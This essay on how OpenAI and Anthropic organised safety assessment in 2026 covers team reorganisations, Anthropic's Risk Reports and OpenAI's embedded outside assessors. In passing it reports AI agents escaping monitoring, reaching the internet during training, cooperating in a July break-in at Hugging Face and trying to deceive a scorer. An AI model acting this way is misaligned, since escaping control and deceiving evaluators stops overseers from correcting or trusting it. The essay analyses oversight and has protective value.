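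OpenAI still had its central team during those weeks, even according to the Financial Times, but nobody put the warnings together in time. The main attraction of such a team is that somebody sees all the dangers together. Constantin reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. Assessment teams exist to judge what models can do, but this one was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a team organised around launches may never have assessed it.

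### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI had already moved the Preparedness team's first leader, Aleksander Madry of MIT, to a job on AI reasoning, and other researchers left the team soon afterwards, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*.

In early February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, a job with base pay of up to $555,000 that it had advertised in December (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Sam Altman wrote that he and Scandinaro would make "the changes we will need across our entire company", which suggests a much broader job than running evaluations.

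The next change came in July, when Johannes Heidecke, whose work as head of safety systems had included the preparedness evaluations, told staff he was leaving. Chief research officer Mark Chen put the safety teams under Amelia "Mia" Glaese, who already led alignment research. She became vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

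Chen gave two reasons. He said publicly that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In a memo that WIRED saw, he told staff that demands on safety kept increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. He was defending his own decision, so he may have stressed whatever made it look necessary. Still, the memo is better evidence that faster releases put pressure on safety work than most of the anonymous complaints about testing time, because it came from a named executive writing to his staff.

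WIRED's report came out on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, so the merger can't have been a response to the attack. The merger probably didn't cause the attack either, since agents in training had been reaching the internet since May.

On 17 August, news sites picked up a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Constantin's account of the report, the company called this streamlining before its stock market listing. The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, including the one that produced ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity,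 for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin, who had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, added the denial to her article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Both sides therefore agree that each main subject has its own senior leader, but they disagree about whether those leaders and their staff still make up a team. The dispute is partly about the word "team", but it matters if the answer determines whether anyone compares results across subjects or can move people from a quiet subject to a busy one. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle either point. It also doesn't mention a head of preparedness, although Engadget had noted in July that the company still had one.

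OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced another reorganisation of this work by late November. It kept making determinations, including for Astra and the GPT-6.2 models, so the new arrangement can evidently handle a launch. But these determinations are very weak evidence of whether the same people have time for research.

These reorganisations may themselves have taken time away from research, because long studies need a manager who remembers why they started. Between February and August, someone working on preparedness would have seen a new head of preparedness arrive, the head of safety systems leave, and a new executive take charge above both. CTech adds that OpenAI had earlier disbanded its teams for AGI readiness and mission alignment. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a report that the teams overseeing alignment of OpenAI's most powerful models were also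 going through a messy reorganisation that summer.

### What specialists can miss

A biologist is more likely than a generalist to notice that a written test misses what goes wrong at the laboratory bench. Splitting the work by subject also means that a crisis in cybersecurity needn't stop the biologists' research. That would have been an advantage in August 2026, when OpenAI was urgently trying to work out how well Astra could hack.

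Constantin objects that no single team has an overall view any more. The July attack is a good example of a danger that no single subject covers. The agents' hacking skill belongs to cybersecurity, their interest in deceiving a scorer is an alignment problem, and their cooperation wasn't clearly anyone's subject. Each specialist could have done careful work on one part without seeing how the parts would combine.

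OpenAI named leaders for the three dangers its framework tracks at launches, but nobody for the five on the framework's research list. Those five include long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, the two that most resemble what happened in 2026. Alignment researchers under Glaese may well be covering most of that list. But if the leaders' subjects match the launch categories exactly, a researcher who wants to study something else has no obvious person to ask for time and computing power.

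### Safety inside research

Critics of the July merger focused on the chain of command. The newsletter writer aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, pointed out that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Chen is in charge of research, so the people who check the models ultimately answer to the person responsible for building them. Schuett's model would keep checking and building apart. Glaese can overrule a safety lead in favour of a training run without anyone outside her division hearing of the disagreement.

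Critics usually underrate the case for the merger. The most serious failures of 2026 happened during training and testing, before any launch decision, and a safety team outside the research division might have learned about them only when a model was nearly ready. Someone in charge of both research and safety can also stop a training run directly, while a head of safety in a separate division would probably have to persuade a research executive first.

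OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September under this arrangement. This is some evidence that the merged structure can stop a release, but state officials and journalists were watching the company closely by then, and it might have held the model back under any structure. A decision to delay a profitable model when nobody outside was paying attention would be better evidence, but outsiders would seldom learn of one.

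The merger could increase or reduce the time available for research. Assessment staff get earlier access to models and can ask the people who train the models for help. But Chen's memo presented the merger as a way to deal with a faster cadence. If it makes assessments quicker, OpenAI could use the time saved to release models more often, just as the invented team's extra launches used up the time that automation had saved.

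### Changing the rules instead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, deals with incentives more than reporting lines. The old policy used one set of thresholds to describe what safe development would require, to assess Anthropic's own models, and to push staff to build safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the revision, thought these purposes interfered with each other, so the new version separates them.

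The assessment moves to Risk Reports, which are meant to remove the pressure to find that models fell short of the higher thresholds. A Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk and explain why the company is going ahead. A finding of high risk does not automatically have such serious consequences, so staff should find it easier to report one.

Anthropic now uses the Frontier Safety Roadmap to motivate staff. It is meant to restore the urgency that disappeared when the old goals seemed out of reach. The Roadmap sets non-binding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". They include projects to reach unprecedented levels of security.

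The third part lists recommendations for the whole industry, including promises that Anthropic no longer wants to keep alone. Among these are security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model, and a "strong argument" that a model with certain dangerous abilities won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause but, as Williams and Freund explain, it still makes some promises unconditionally, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

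The revision also changes what staff must decide at each launch, from whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job to whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In February, models were presumably further from the new threshold than from the old one, so the decision should have been easier for a while. But Anthropic must now also produce a Risk Report every three to six months, as well as its system cards. Williams and Freund note that the two overlap, which should limit the extra work. It is hard to tell from outside whether staff end up with more time or less.

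The first Risk Report offers disappointingly little evidence that the new format makes people franker. Its section on automated research relied on the Opus 4.6 staff survey, which Anthropic conducted before the new policy took effect, and repeated the inaccurate count of none out of sixteen. A first report can be excused for using evidence gathered under the old incentives. The report also concluded that the risk was very low, which a company would write if it was under pressure or if it was honest and the risk really was very low. The format will therefore not be tested until Anthropic has to report something worse.

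METR's review of that section is more encouraging. The policy requires an outside review only when Anthropic decides that it has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in dangerous fields. By Anthropic's own account, Opus 4.6 was far below that level, so the company seems to have invited METR voluntarily. METR then found the error. In November, METR published another assessment, of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the finding of a significant speedup raised concern in the field. Unwelcome findings can evidently come out under the new policy, though outsiders had a large part in producing them in both cases.

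The Roadmap is harder to judge. According to Karnofsky, when Anthropic was writing it, staff asked who would have to be involved in each goal and whether those people thought it was possible. This is a sensible way to avoid impossible goals, but it means that meeting most of the goals would prove little. It would be more convincing if a goal made staff do something they had been putting off, as the old policy did with the jailbreak classifiers.

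Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff, or a minimum investment, for the Roadmap's safety goals. Such a promise would bear directly on crowding out, since it would still hold in a month with two launches, and outsiders could check it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have made one.

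The text of a policy may matter less than this discussion implies. The revision removed the old policy's reference to cyber operations, but six weeks later Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, largely because of its skill at writing exploits. Staff evidently kept studying the danger after the revision, and the company acted on what they found. It's unclear whether it would have done the same if the finding had been less commercially convenient.

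Risk Reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. If OpenAI had followed a similar rule, it might have assessed the prototype behind most of the July attack. But the break-in happened less than seven weeks after the first known escapes in May, so a periodic report could easily have come too late.

### Letting outsiders check

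In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow, including giving OpenAI time to fix problems before publishing them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations.

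Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against the company's intentions and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, will review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor training runs. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. The new assessors will go further by examining training and internal use, where the 2026 failures happened.

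The four organisations probably won't relieve OpenAI's assessment staff much. None of them will decide whether a model has crossed a biological or cybersecurity threshold, so OpenAI's staff still have to do all of that work before each launch. Apollo's six people for four months come to about 100 person-weeks, close to what the invented team spent on one automated assessment, but Apollo isn't taking over an assessment. Goodfire comes closest to reducing the staff's work because, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

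The programme creates new work for OpenAI. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce explains that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, answer requests for more access, provide devices and computing, and read the report in advance to ask for redactions. OpenAI's researchers also have to explain their tests to Transluce's staff. Some of that time may be well spent, since explaining a test to a knowledgeable outsider is a good way to find its flaws. OpenAI can also stop running any tests that Transluce shows to be useless.

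The outsiders have time to follow a question without a product release depending on the answer, and the company's own assessors often don't. METR may study only one training run, but within it METR can set its own priorities and decide what to look for next. This freedom is quite close to what critics of framework duties want for the companies' own staff.

Many researchers say the access falls far short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the field has no standards yet for embedded assessments,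 and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. The lack of access to messages matters because, in the weeks before the July attack, the important evidence was what various employees had seen and told one another. An outsider limited to approved interviews and selected files might have missed it.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be independent if the company under investigation has the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the agreements support much of the criticism. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed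 the choice of assessors but noted that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which people who want stricter compliance would most like to know.

He also quotes the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, who had all been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They think the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Mowshowitz adds that their dismissal may discourage other staff from sharing information with assessors.

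The assessors kept some useful rights. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo can disclose when the company declines to confirm something. Transluce's full findings will also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they will reach directors who don't report to Glaese, Chen or Altman. This is close to what Schuett wanted from internal audit. However, the findings can't cover what OpenAI never showed the assessors.

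The incidents that OpenAI disclosed at two testing partners in August show that outside checking also needs supervision. Bringing assessors on site should make such incidents less likely, but it means more work for the staff who run the secure environment.

There are also few organisations that can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum. In 2026, METR alone has reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report, assessed its use of AI in research, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and agreed to study OpenAI's largest training run. If every developer wants an embedded assessment for every major model, METR will have to work to launch schedules too, and its researchers may find it just as hard to protect time for questions that nobody has asked yet.
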